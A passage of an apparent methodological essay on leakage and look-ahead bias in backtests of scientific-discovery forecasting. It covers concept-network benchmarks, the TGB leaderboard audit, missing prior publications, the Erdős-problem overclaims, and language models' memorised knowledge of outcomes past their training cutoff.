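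The pairs with BERT would have been useless as suggestions, regardless of their effect on the score, because nobody in 2017 could have combined language models with something that did not exist yet.

In Science4Cast, concepts without links made the task harder for methods that rely on counting links, as the baseline's low score on the practice set showed. Entrants also adapted to these concepts. Moutinho and colleagues tried a formula that summed the two concepts' link counts and added a weighted term based on their product. On the practice set, the formula worked best when that term had no weight. The term was zero for most of the practice pairs, so the mix of pairs may have determined which formula they used.

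Andrades and Ñanculef suggest that their neural network learned two separate tasks, predicting whether two established neighbourhoods would join and predicting whether one would absorb "a new, arbitrary node". The second task is all that a program can do with BERT in the table.

Tran and Xie (2021), in *Improving random walk rankings with feature selection and imputation*, used the look-ahead more directly. They reasoned that a concept missing from the earlier network is "simply a node born in the future", and gave it the average features of concepts that had appeared recently. Including such concepts in training raised the AUC of all their models by about 0.02, a large gain in a competition where they finished second, 0.01 behind the winner. Among these entries, this result comes closest to measuring the look-ahead's effect, but the gain may not be due only to the look-ahead, because filling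 in missing values sensibly might help with any list of concepts.

To measure the effect of look-ahead directly, one would rebuild the list using only papers up to the cutoff date and run the same methods again. Krenn and colleagues, Gu and Krenn, and Marwitz and colleagues do not report doing this. Their descriptions of their methods suggest that their lists contain look-ahead, but its effect on their scores could be large or small.

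The inference is also weaker for the two later studies. Gu and Krenn compiled their list of concepts from 2.4 million preprints posted up to February 2023 and tested forecasts for 2019–2022, but they seem to have left most concepts that did not exist yet out of the candidate pairs. Their 37,960 concepts form 720 million pairs. They count about 694 million unlinked pairs in January 2023 but only 689 million in 2016. Links never disappear from their network, so the 2016 count must exclude some pairs, most likely those with concepts that had not yet appeared. Leaving out about 840 concepts, 2% of the list, would explain the count even if the network had no links in 2016.

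In the materials science study, too, every concept in the test must already have been linked to others in the network. Each of the 2,000,000 test pairs was two, three or four steps apart, and a concept without links has no path to any other. In both studies, look-ahead would come mainly from the rule about how often a concept had to appear.

### Frequency thresholds that count later papers

Marwitz and colleagues kept only concepts that appeared at least three times in their corpus. The corpus runs from 1955 to 2022, so the count seems to include the test years, 2020–2022.

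Suppose two phrases had each appeared in two abstracts by the end of 2019. If only one of them appears again, in 2021, only that one stays on the list. Every listed concept with just two abstracts at the cutoff date is therefore certain to appear in at least one more during the test, and each new abstract can form links. Gu and Krenn set a higher minimum of nine preprints for a two-word phrase and six for a longer one, so a two-word phrase with four preprints at the end of 2019 needed five more by February 2023 to be listed.

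Omitting phrases that never caught on from the list probably raises precision, because all their pairs would have been misses. The effect on AUC is less clear. A program that relies on popularity would have correctly ranked those pairs near the bottom, so omitting them removes many easy comparisons. But the same list supplies the training pairs, so a program can learn that rare concepts tend to grow. That pattern would be much weaker in a real forecast, because the list would include phrases that are about to fall out of use.

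A researcher can prevent this leakage by counting only the papers that were public at the cutoff date, and doing the same for each earlier date the program trains on.

### Dates, citations and author records

A wrong publication date can put a link on the wrong side of the cutoff. Suppose a preprint combined two concepts in 2018 and a journal published it in 2020. If the database has only the journal's date, the pair counts as unlinked at the end of 2019, and predicting the link counts as a successful forecast even though the preprint was already public. Other researchers may have followed up on the preprint by then, giving the two concepts more shared neighbours, which makes the link easier to predict and raises the score. Gu and Krenn took their links from journal papers in OpenAlex, so their test may include some cases like this.

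Dates can also be too early, for instance when a data set combines the date of a preprint's first version with the abstract of its latest one. If an author adds "diffusion model" to a 2018 abstract in 2021, the new link is dated 2018. The pair drops out of the test because it already looks linked, but each concept gains a neighbour it did not yet have, which may help the program forecast other pairs. Storing every version with the day it went online prevents both errors.

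Citation counts are a more obvious risk because they keep growing. Gu and Krenn used OpenAlex data up to April 2023, which give each paper's total citations and its citations in every year since 2012. Using the totals in a forecast from 2019 would reveal which papers did well over the next three years. Gu and Krenn describe their features as using totals up to the year of the forecast, so they seem to have avoided this. One of their results supports that reading, because a concept's average total citations had an AUC of only 0.52 on its own, and a total that included later years would probably have done better.

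Yearly counts still have a smaller problem, because a database may add missing references or merge duplicate records years later. Only a copy saved at the time shows what a forecaster would have seen. The same is true of author records. If a program describes a 2015 paper by its authors' current affiliations or career citations, it can pick out the people who later became prominent, which would raise its score.

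### Text encoders trained on later papers

Marwitz and colleagues computed their concept embeddings only from text available up to the cutoff year. Otherwise, papers from 2021 could have moved the embedding of a new material closer to that of "solar cell".

The precaution does not cover the encoder, the language model that turns the text into numbers. The encoder was MatSciBERT, a version of BERT for materials science. If its training data included papers from the test years, it may have learned associations from them that affect how it represents even an old abstract, which would raise the score.

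Their comparison with ordinary BERT limits how much this can matter. BERT dates from 2018, so it cannot have learned from papers published in 2020–2022. It had an AUC of 0.855, compared with 0.886 for MatSciBERT, so most of the text's predictive value does not depend on a newer encoder. The remaining 0.03 could come from MatSciBERT's better knowledge of materials science, from later papers or from both. Distinguishing these explanations would require a materials science encoder trained entirely on papers from before 2020.

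Llama 2, the language model that extracted the concepts, dates from 2023. It often rephrased what it found, so it may sometimes have given an old idea its later name. An older extraction program would avoid this but would be somewhat less accurate.

### Settings chosen on the test period

A researcher who tries several settings and reports the one with the best test score has let the outcome influence the forecast. The reported score tends to be too high because it is the best of several.

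Moutinho and colleagues report that after choosing their settings on the practice set, they ran "some more manual tests on the competition set", and their best AUC rose from 0.914 to 0.919. Tran and Xie also compared several versions of their model on the test set. Logistic regression scored 0.925 and the neural network they submitted scored 0.927, so the choice made little difference. Gu and Krenn chose the settings for all four of their models on a single task, the forecast for 2019–2022 with a threshold of ten citations, and kept those settings for the rest of their benchmark.

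The gains in Science4Cast were small partly because the test was so large. Luck can raise scores more when few links form. The materials science test had only 307 new links, so an AUC of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.01, and choosing the best of many similar models could add about that much by chance. A researcher can avoid this by choosing every setting on an earlier period and running the final test once.

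### A leak that researchers measured

Leakage is common in research that uses machine learning. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan catalogued it across scientific fields in a 2023 survey, and Fonseca cites work on it in finance, network security and the detection of Android malware. In *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) audited part of the Temporal Graph Benchmark (TGB), a widely used set of tests for forecasting in networks that change over time, and measured the effect of leakage on the forecasts.

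Wang, Qu and colleagues examined the task of predicting how a node in a network will divide its future activity, such as how a listener will split their time among music genres. The other data sets cover Reddit posts, cryptocurrency token transfers and trade in farm products between countries. Simple methods that reuse past answers had often done better on this task than neural networks designed for changing networks. The researchers asked whether those answers would have been available when the methods used them.

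According to TGB's documentation, each answer in the music, Reddit and token data summarises the week after its date. A check of 20 dates from each data set, with up to 300 nodes per date, compared the answers with what the nodes did on each day from eight days before the date to eight days after. An answer that covered a week should have resembled all seven days. In the Reddit and token data, the answers instead most resembled a single day, five days after their date. Every sampled node was active on that day, as it had to be to have an answer, while fewer than 75% were active on any other day. The code that generated the answers confirmed the result. In the music data, the matching day was five or six days after the date.

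An answer dated Monday thus described what happened the following Saturday. The test program scored Monday's forecast and gave the method the answer before Tuesday's forecast, which was about Sunday. On Tuesday the method therefore already had Saturday's data, and it was forecasting one day ahead instead of about five.

The trade data had a different fault. Each year's trade records had the same date as the question about that year, so the program processed about 19,000 of the relevant records before the forecast. A simple counter that added them up scored a perfect 1.000, compared with 0.855 when it could use only earlier years.

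Wang, Qu and colleagues then reran the tests with two changes. Methods received only activity from before the date of each question, and they received past answers only after the period those answers covered had ended. The changes also applied to training, because a model trained with answers that arrive too early learns to rely on them. On the music, Reddit and token data, methods that used past answers lost 3% to 17% of their scores, while those that used only the record of activity were essentially unaffected.

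This changed the rankings. NAVIS, the best published method, has one version that uses past answers and one that uses recorded activity. The table gives their scores, out of 1, and their ranks among the eight methods in the audit.

| Data | NAVIS version | Score before correction | Score after | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | past answers | 0.527 | 0.501 | 4 | 6 |
| Music | activity | 0.520 | 0.520 | 6 | 3 |
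| Reddit | past answers | 0.569 | 0.549 | 4 | 6 |
| Reddit | activity | 0.552 | 0.552 | 7 | 5 |
| Tokens | past answers | 0.513 | 0.439 | 1 | 7 |
| Tokens | activity | 0.444 | 0.444 | 7 | 5 |

The version of NAVIS that used past answers was ahead on all three data sets before the correction and behind on all three afterwards, when a weighted combination of simple long-run averages came first. Anyone who chose a version from the uncorrected leaderboard would have picked the worse one. The faulty files had not changed since 2023, so the leak affected every published result that used them with the official test program.

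One of the leaks hardly mattered. The program read activity in batches, which let through around 100 records dated after each question. Removing them changed the scores of two simple counters by at most 0.0002, because the records came from the next few hours and the answer concerned a day almost a week later. How much harm a leak does depends on how closely it relates to the answer. A concept list compiled too late reveals that a new concept will appear, but not which concepts it will connect to. It may therefore do less harm than the early answers in TGB did, which is a reason to measure its effect rather than assume it is large.

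### Point-in-time data

The general remedy is to record when each item became available and withhold it from the forecaster until that date. Data with such records are called point-in-time data. For a concept network, this means keeping dated versions of abstracts and old copies of citation databases, and compiling a new concept list for every cutoff date. Sun and colleagues already restrict concept names this way in their computer vision test. Evaluators can then count links to concepts coined after the cutoff separately, because the method could not have forecast them.

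Krenn and colleagues checked their benchmark for leakage, but the footnote that reports these "numerous additional tests" does not describe them, so it is unclear whether they covered the concept list. Even a clean result would leave some doubt, because a detector cannot prove that there are no leaks. In an experiment by Fonseca with 33 planted leaks, a detector that compared pairs of runs missed 18, and one that divided the data into different time windows missed all 33. Fonseca's own checker, which uses the date each item becomes available, missed none but also rejected some programs that had no leak. Fonseca proves that no checker can certify every possible program, but certification is possible when a fixed schedule determines when items become available.

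A first test of the Science4Cast list would be to train and score the methods again using only concepts that have links, which would show how much their scores and rankings depend on concepts without links. This would still leave 669,884 of the million test pairs. It would also need little computing time, since Tran and Xie's whole model runs in about ten minutes on a single eight-core computer. The test would not remove the effect of choosing concepts by their later use. That would require a new list built from papers up to 2017.

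## Predicted discoveries that had already been published

Marwitz and colleagues asked ten materials scientists to assess pairs of concepts that had no link in their network. Of the 292 pairs the scientists classified, they found 77 interesting and 99 nonsensical, were unsure about nine, and already knew the other 107. Marwitz and colleagues sorted the known pairs into 36 trivial or very general combinations and 71 that had already been published. Those 71, nearly a quarter of the suggestions, were therefore in print before the program made them or soon afterwards.

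Papers missing from a network cause the program to present known combinations as new to people looking for ideas. Someone running a backtest may also mistake the next recorded paper on such a combination for the first one and credit the program with forecasting it.

### What the scientists recognised

Each scientist received a personal list. The program took the concepts, usually 100 to 400, from the abstracts of that person's recent papers and ranked the unlinked pairs that contained at least one of them. Nine scientists went through their lists in half-hour interviews, and the tenth sent comments.

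When both concepts came from the scientist's own papers, 31% of the pairs were already published, compared with 21% of the rest. Researchers may have explored combinations within a specialty more thoroughly. The scientists may also have missed published pairs outside their specialty, since people know the papers in their own specialty best and many of the suggestions contained concepts that the scientists had never heard of. If so, the true number is higher than 71.

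On the other hand, some of the 71 may be successful forecasts. The network's papers end in 2022, and the program produced at least one of its suggestions in December 2023. Marwitz and colleagues think the 71 combinations were missing from the network because the papers containing them were very recent or outside their collection. If a combination was first published in 2023, ranking it highly using papers up to the end of 2022 was a successful forecast. It would count as an error in a backtest only if it had been published before the cutoff date. Marwitz and colleagues don't give the papers' dates, so it is unclear how many of the 71 are errors.

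The sample is also small. The published share ranged from 11% of one scientist's suggestions to 60% of another's, and the second scientist accounts for 18 of the 71. If the ten were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average scientist would be about 14% to 36%. The other categories were not very stable either. Several times, a scientist called a pair nonsensical and then reconsidered, sometimes after reading a paragraph on how the two concepts might fit together.

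### How papers go missing

Marwitz and colleagues downloaded 490,188 records from materials science venues in OpenAlex, but only 259,913 (53%) had both a title and an abstract. They then applied further filters, including removing very short and very long abstracts, non-English papers and papers without a materials science tag, which left about 221,000. Some of the records without abstracts were probably editorials or notices, so the loss of research papers may be smaller than the drop in records.

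If each paper had an independent 53% chance of being in the collection, the network would miss 47% of the combinations covered by one paper, 22% of those covered by two and 10% of those covered by three. In practice, gaps are rarely independent. A combination that appears only in Japanese journals or in patents is missing however many documents cover it. The same is true of work that appears only in online posts, as much alignment research does.

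A paper in the collection can still fail to produce a link. One of the 71 pairs joined "domain structure" and "energy dispersive X-ray spectroscopy", a common way to identify the elements in a sample. Authors often leave such routine measurements out of the abstract.

Concept extraction also loses links. When three people marked the concepts in the same five abstracts, their average agreement was only 0.345 out of 1, so even careful readers choose different phrases. The materials science network has some duplicate nodes, such as "compound semiconductor" and "semiconductor compound".

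Gu and Krenn describe their unlinked pairs of concepts as never investigated together "in any scientific paper", but their data show only that no title or abstract in OpenAlex contains both.

### An old combination counted as a forecast

Suppose that in a backtest, 1,000,000 pairs look unlinked at the cutoff date, but 5,000 of them have an earlier paper that the database lacks. During the test window, 20% of those 5,000 pairs gain a recorded paper, compared with 0.1% of the other 995,000. The size of this difference is an assumption, but its direction is plausible, because someone has already thought the 5,000 pairs worth a paper and may write another.

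The database then shows 1,000 + 995 = 1,995 apparent first links, and just over half of them are old. In general,

$$\text{old share} = \frac{mq}{mq + (N-m)p}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs that look unlinked, $m$ is the number with a missed earlier paper, and $q$ and $p$ are the rates at which old and new pairs gain a recorded paper.

The next table varies the coverage of the database. It assumes that 10,000 combinations have exactly one earlier paper each and that 995,000 have none. Coverage is the share of those 10,000 papers that the database contains.

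| Coverage | Old pairs that look unlinked | Old pairs that gain a recorded paper | New pairs that gain one | Old share of apparent first links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 1,000 | 995 | 50% |
| 80% | 2,000 | 400 | 995 | 29% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 200 | 995 | 17% |
| 99% | 100 | 20 | 995 | 2% |

Even at 90% coverage, one apparent first link in six is old. (A better database would also record more of the later papers, but this would raise both rates by about the same factor and leave the shares unchanged.)

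As a result, a program that cannot forecast new combinations at all may still score well. Suppose that, at 50% coverage, a program flags half of the 5,000 old pairs, because they resemble pairs already linked, and a random 1% of the others. It flags 12,450 pairs in total. About 510 of these gain a recorded paper, including 500 old pairs and ten new ones. The precision is 4.1%, about 20 times the base rate, and the AUC is 0.62, but the AUC on the new combinations alone is 0.5.

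The rarer new links are, the fewer missing papers it takes to distort the result. Suppose 400 of the two million pairs in the materials science test had an earlier paper that was missing from the data, and a fifth of those pairs later gained a recorded one. Then 80 of the 307 links counted as new would actually be old. Marwitz and colleagues do not report checking the 307 for earlier papers.

Missing papers can also make a program look worse than it is. If the first paper on a predicted combination appears during the test window in a journal that the database doesn't cover, the forecast counts as a miss. Which error is larger depends on the database.

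### Precedents in journals and patents

The argument about precedents is older than these networks. In *Literature-Related Discovery*, Kostoff, Block and colleagues (2007) reviewed the best-known work in the field Swanson founded and concluded that most of the field's methods had not yet produced a discovery. Ronald Kostoff, of the US Office of Naval Research, had searched papers and patents for earlier versions of ideas that others had presented as new.

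Swanson's proposal that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease was the most famous of these ideas. Kostoff and colleagues found several earlier papers that connected fish oil or its constituents with diseases of the blood vessels. A 1984 paper by Woodcock and colleagues was titled *Beneficial effect of fish oil on blood viscosity in peripheral vascular disease*, and peripheral vascular disease is a category that often includes Raynaud's.

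None of these papers mentioned Raynaud's, so whether they count as precedents depends on how broadly one reads Swanson's claim. Kostoff and colleagues call fish oil "an incremental discovery at best" but also count it among the roughly 130 potential discoveries for Raynaud's that they credit to their own method.

Kostoff and colleagues have a much stronger case about curcumin, a compound in turmeric. In 2004 Padmini Srinivasan and colleagues used a program and data from November 2003 to propose it as a treatment for retinal diseases, inflammatory bowel diseases and multiple sclerosis. Kostoff and colleagues found a paper from June 2002 on curcumin and multiple sclerosis, and another from December 2002 that suggested it for inflammatory bowel disease. A patent application published in October 2002 covered both bowel and retinal disease.

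Srinivasan's program had missed these documents because it relied on the subject headings that indexers assign to papers in MEDLINE, a large database of medical research. The relevant words were usually in the abstract but not always in the headings, and indexers take some time to add headings to new papers. The program did not search patents. Abstracts are also missing from almost all MEDLINE records from before 1975 and from many in the following decade, which Swanson's search for fish oil covered.

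Sometimes a method misses papers that are in its data. Van der Eijk and colleagues reported in 2004 that hearing loss and macular degeneration, an eye disease, had no direct connection in their set of 13,423 medical records. When Kostoff and colleagues repeated the search, they found 13 papers that mentioned both.

The dispute over the LitLinker program is closest to the problem with concept networks, because LitLinker's developers, Meliha Yetisgen-Yildiz and Wanda Pratt, tested it with a backtest. They ran it on medical papers from before 2004 and compared its suggestions for Alzheimer's disease, migraine and schizophrenia with papers from the next 21 months. The share of suggestions that came true was 2.5% for migraine, 7.5% for schizophrenia and somewhere in between for Alzheimer's. They described one suggestion for each disease in detail, and Kostoff found earlier journal papers or patents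 for all three. Because so few suggestions came true, a small number of already published combinations could account for much of the success.

Pratt and Yetisgen-Yildiz objected that it was too harsh to count patents, which their program had never searched. Kostoff and colleagues replied that they took the word "discovery" literally, and would have objected much less to the claim that a search of MEDLINE had found no earlier work. In their own studies, they found most of the precedents in patents, so they would have reported many more discoveries if they hadn't searched them. Patents matter to a claim that nobody has had the idea before, even if they matter little in a test of whether a program can predict what MEDLINE will contain.

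### Ideas that are new to their reader

A suggestion can be useful even if it has already been published. Kostoff and colleagues have a separate category, "innovation", for links that are known but underused. They say Swanson may have sped up the use of fish oil for Raynaud's without being the first to connect the two.

More recently, Google's AI co-scientist, a system of language models that proposes and ranks hypotheses, suggested drugs for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Fanatical Futurist (2025) reprinted a New Scientist report in which Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics pointed out that researchers already knew these drugs were antifibrotic. "There is nothing new here," he said. But Gary Peltz of Stanford University tested three of them on miniature livers grown from human cells, and two showed promise. He also tested two drugs he had picked himself, and neither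 showed promise, although they had more evidence behind them.

The experiment was very small, and Google paid for it. If exactly two of the five drugs worked, three picks made at random, as many as the co-scientist made, would include both 30% of the time. Still, Peltz got two leads that were not among his own choices, and it hardly mattered to him that the drugs' effect on fibrosis was already known.

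The 71 published combinations were of little use to the materials scientists, who recognised them, but a newcomer to the field might have learned something from many of them.

### The co-scientist and the stolen tails

The co-scientist also reproduced an unpublished finding about how cf-PICIs, pieces of bacterial DNA, some of which carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread from one species to another. They can build the head of a virus but not the tail, which a virus needs to get its DNA into a cell. José Penadés of Imperial College London and his colleagues had found in experiments that cf-PICIs take tails from many kinds of phage, the viruses that infect bacteria. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) asked the co-scientist how cf-PICIs spread between species, and its top-ranked hypothesis matched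 the experimental finding.

Part of the answer was already in print, though the system could not have looked up all of it. In 2023 the team had published a paper on how cf-PICIs steal phage tails, and the system received that paper. According to New Scientist, the researchers had believed that cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, and later discovered that cf-PICIs could also pick up tails outside the cell. Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* adds that the tails can come from unrelated phages. Penadés told New Scientist that everything had already been published, "but in different bits".

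The hypothesis was therefore a correct extension of a published result, a step that took the researchers themselves years of experiments. New Scientist suggests that the system may have reached it by missing the apparent limitation that had held the humans back. Google's paper, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, says that the system had "only minimal background information" and took two days. A reader who hasn't heard of the 2023 paper could easily overestimate how much the system worked out on its own. Running the system again without that paper would give a better estimate.

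### Erdős problems that were only listed as open

Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, made a similar mistake in October 2025. He wrote that the language model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more, according to The Decoder. These are questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of them online. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had not known about. The post has since been deleted.

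Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe the searches in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They list ten problems with published solutions and ten others with partial progress in the literature. At the end of October 2025, Bloom's site marked 685 of 1,105 problems as open. They explain that "open" in practice meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and not found one. An open problem on the site resembles an unlinked pair in a concept network, because the answer may exist somewhere the list's compiler has not looked.

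GPT-5's searches were useful because mathematicians had wasted time on problems that others had already solved. But the label continued to mislead people. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto posted a proof of Problem 333, which he and Liam Price believed was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved on its own before any human had. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts. An AI solution to Problem 397 had a less obvious precedent. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the problem had appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, so a search of journals would probably have missed it.

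A public register of AI work on Erdős problems gives a rough idea of how often this happens. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) summarises the register, which lists just over 80 results that an AI system produced without significant human help and for which nobody knew of comparable earlier work at the time. People later found such work for about 30% of them. That share could rise as people keep looking, and it could be unrepresentative because the register relies on what its contributors report.

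Google DeepMind's study of 700 problems marked as open had an even higher share of old answers. It resolved 13 of them, mostly by finding earlier solutions. Quanta Magazine counts nine such cases and *From Solvers to Research* counts eight.

AI has since solved Erdős problems that really were open. In May 2026, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, and leading mathematicians confirmed the result and its importance. The October announcement was wrong because OpenAI's staff trusted the label "open", and they would have made that mistake however capable the model was.

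### Checking for earlier work

Kostoff and colleagues require at least four checks before they call an idea a potential discovery. They search the literature on the problem for the proposed solution, check whether papers that cite the source of the idea mention the problem, search patents, and ask an expert. They also recommend searching for alternative terms. For example, Woodcock's paper on fish oil would turn up in a search for "peripheral vascular disease" but not in one for "Raynaud's".

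Language models have made such literature searches much easier. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, relies mainly on AI agents to find problems and check that they are still open. Its compilers repeat the checks, and in one review they removed a problem because the answer was already in the literature.

A language model can also help choose among suggestions without checking whether they are new. Marwitz and colleagues had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus pick the most promising pairs from the scientists' lists. The scientists found 24 of the 53 picks interesting, compared with 37 of the other 213 pairs. But the researchers didn't ask for a search in either of their two prompts, and in at least one they wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had combined the concepts yet.

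In a backtest, the pairs that connected are the most useful to check. The materials science test had few enough of these pairs to search for earlier papers on each, then recompute the scores without the pairs that were already known. A paper published before the cutoff date shows that the combination was already known, while one from the test window confirms the forecast.

A search that finds nothing makes earlier work less likely but cannot rule it out. Suppose that 25 of a program's 100 suggestions are old, about the share in the interviews, and that a search finds the earlier paper 80% of the time when there is one. The search removes 20 old suggestions and leaves five among the 80 that still look new, about 6%. A second search with the same success rate would leave one old suggestion among 76 if its misses were independent of the first search's. In practice, two searches often miss the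 same paper because neither covers its language or archive.

The 80% is an assumption, but researchers can measure a search's success rate by trying it on combinations with known precedents. The 71 pairs that the materials scientists recognised would be a good first test.

Deciding what counts as the same idea can also be hard. One pair the scientists found interesting was "conventional ceramic" and "graphene oxide". Numerous studies had already combined the two, usually by making them separately and then mixing them. Marwitz and colleagues present the suggestion as valuable because it matched a different method, in which a thin layer of iron oxide forms directly on graphene. Researchers had tried that method and obtained a promising battery material, but they had never published the work, so no literature search could have found it.

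## Language models that already know the outcome

A researcher can inspect and rebuild the files that contain the leaks in a concept network. Leaks are harder to remove from a language model, because what it learned from later text stays in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Giving the model only old papers does not remove that knowledge, just as it did not for the text encoder in the materials science test.

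In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, whether a company's share price rose or fell on a given day. The prompt contained the company's name, its stock ticker and the date, but no news. For Kodak on July 29, 2020, the model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". The day before, Kodak had announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and its shares then rose by as much as 318%. The training data almost certainly included coverage of both events. If the prompt had included the headline about the loan, the forecast would have been correct, but the researchers could not have told whether it came from the headline or from memory.

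### Resolution date and training cutoff

Whether a model can know an answer depends mainly on the question's resolution date and the model's training cutoff. The resolution date is the day the answer becomes known. For a pair of concepts, that is the day the first joint paper appears or, if none does, the day the test window closes. The training cutoff is the date after which the model's training data contain little or nothing. The model may have learned the outcome only if the question resolved before the training cutoff. Stating a cutoff date in the prompt changes neither the resolution date nor the training cutoff.

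Training data can contain hints about the outcome of a question that is still open when training ends. For a question that runs from January 2024 to the end of 2025, a model trained up to October 2024 may have nine months of such hints. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting systems, therefore drops a question for any model whose training cutoff came after the question opened.

Developers' stated training cutoffs are only a rough guide to what a model knows. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past the stated date, and that this date may cover only the main training data and not the user feedback added later. The release date is a safer limit, provided that nobody has since updated the standing instructions the model receives with every query.

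### The formal condition

Suppose that $X_t$ is everything a forecaster could know at time $t$, and $\mu(X_t)$ is the best possible forecast from it. The outcome is then

$$Y_{t+1} = \mu(X_t) + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

where $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is the surprise, the part that nobody could have foreseen. An honest forecast $\hat{\mu}_t$ cannot be related to the surprise, however skilled the forecaster. Look-ahead bias is present when

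$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat{\mu}_t, \varepsilon_{t+1}) \neq 0$$

that is, when forecasts tend to be higher or lower in step with surprises. Gao and colleagues model a contaminated forecast as $\hat{\mu}_t = \mu(X_t) + \gamma L_t \varepsilon_{t+1}$, where $L_t$ is how much of the outcome the model has memorised and $\gamma$ is how far that memory affects its forecasts. Both lie between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose a pair of concepts has a 2% chance of connecting by 2022, based on the literature of 2019, and they do connect. The surprise is 0.98. If $\gamma L_t$ is 0.5, the model's forecast is 0.02 + 0.49 = 0.51. For another pair with the same 2% chance that does not connect, the surprise is −0.02 and the forecast is 0.01. The model appears to have distinguished two pairs that looked the same in 2019.

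The Brier score shows how much this helps. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. For the pair that connected, the honest forecast scores 0.96 and the contaminated one 0.24, so using half of the memory removes three-quarters of the error.

Nobody can observe the surprise separately from the outcome, so the condition cannot be checked on a single forecast. An accurate forecast might reflect skill, memory or both.

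### Telling a model to ignore later events

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested the simplest remedy by telling nine models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. They used 201 questions that had resolved before every model's training cutoff and 276 that resolved after all the cutoffs. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the gap in performance. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage.

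Asking the models to write out their reasoning did not solve the problem. More than 98% of the written reasoning did not mention later events, yet the models still did better on the old questions. The difference in Brier score was larger for the three models trained to reason at length (0.097) than for the other six (0.067), although the reasoning of those three mentioned later events slightly less often.

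This is probably because an instruction changes what a model writes more than what it has learned. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested three models that were told to answer as of an earlier date. They gave the right answer for that date about 82.5% of the time when a question asked directly about a later fact, but only about 19% of the time when a later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model asked to say as of 2018 when the Tokyo Olympics would take place should answer 2020, because nobody yet knew that a pandemic would delay them.

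Two reasoning models did much better on the indirect questions, scoring roughly 50% and 70%, and *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports further gains from recall-based prompts. These results do not contradict the finding of Li and colleagues, because choosing the answer that fits an earlier date is easier than producing a probability unaffected by anything learned after that date. Readers can also see when a model chooses the wrong answer, but not when later knowledge has shifted a probability.

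A research forecast is closer to the harder task. A model told that it is 2018 could use its knowledge of the vision transformer, which came out in 2020, to rank "transformer" and "image recognition" highly without mentioning it.

### Leakage or an ageing model

An obvious check for leakage is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. But the later scores may be lower even if the model never memorised an outcome, because its training data contain little about new governments, products or research methods.

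Li and colleagues tried to rule out that their later questions were simply harder. They compared two models that did about equally well on questions whose outcomes neither could have known. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data reached roughly the end of that year, scored 0.136, which was better than the 0.204 scored by GPT-5.1, whose training cutoff was in September. These questions were therefore not harder for every model. However, DeepSeek-V3.2's more recent background knowledge would have helped it even without the answers.

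In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (August 2026) show how misleading the comparison can be. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's training cutoff, so none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. Four of the five models still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions than on the later half, by 0.044 to 0.061 in Brier score relative to a human crowd's forecasts. When Zhang and Stadie compared all five over the same few months of 2026, the differences shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017 and none was statistically significant, so the original gaps came from the length of the test periods rather than from leakage.

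They also prove that more questions cannot solve the problem. Let $m$ be the model's measured error on a question and $m_0$ the error it would have made using only legitimate knowledge. The inflation is the average difference on questions that resolved before the training cutoff:

$$B = \mathbb{E}[m_0 - m \mid \text{resolved before the training cutoff}]$$

The scores give $m$ but not $m_0$. If the average Brier score on the old questions is 0.10, the inflation could be anything from 0 to 0.90, judging from the scores alone. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a test is free of leakage, because the scores on the old questions might have been worse without it.

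### Estimating the inflation

Estimating $B$ requires outside information, and one source is the training cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as questions move further past the cutoff, but memory of outcomes should stop there, so a sudden jump in error at that date suggests leakage. The jump measures leakage only near the cutoff, and Zhang and Stadie advise against using it to correct a whole backtest without further assumptions.

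The effect of ageing can also be estimated from a second, clean model, which cannot have known any of the outcomes but whose knowledge ages in the same way. If the tested model's Brier score worsens from 0.10 on the old questions to 0.18 on the new ones, while the clean model's worsens from 0.15 to 0.19, ageing accounts for 0.04 of the tested model's 0.08 change. The remaining 0.04 is the estimated inflation, so the leakage-adjusted score on the old questions is 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14. The clean model need not be as good as the tested one, but ageing must affect its scores in the same way. When Zhang and Stadie used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the comparison, one model showed an apparent inflation of 0.055, but the same model showed no significant inflation against a better match.

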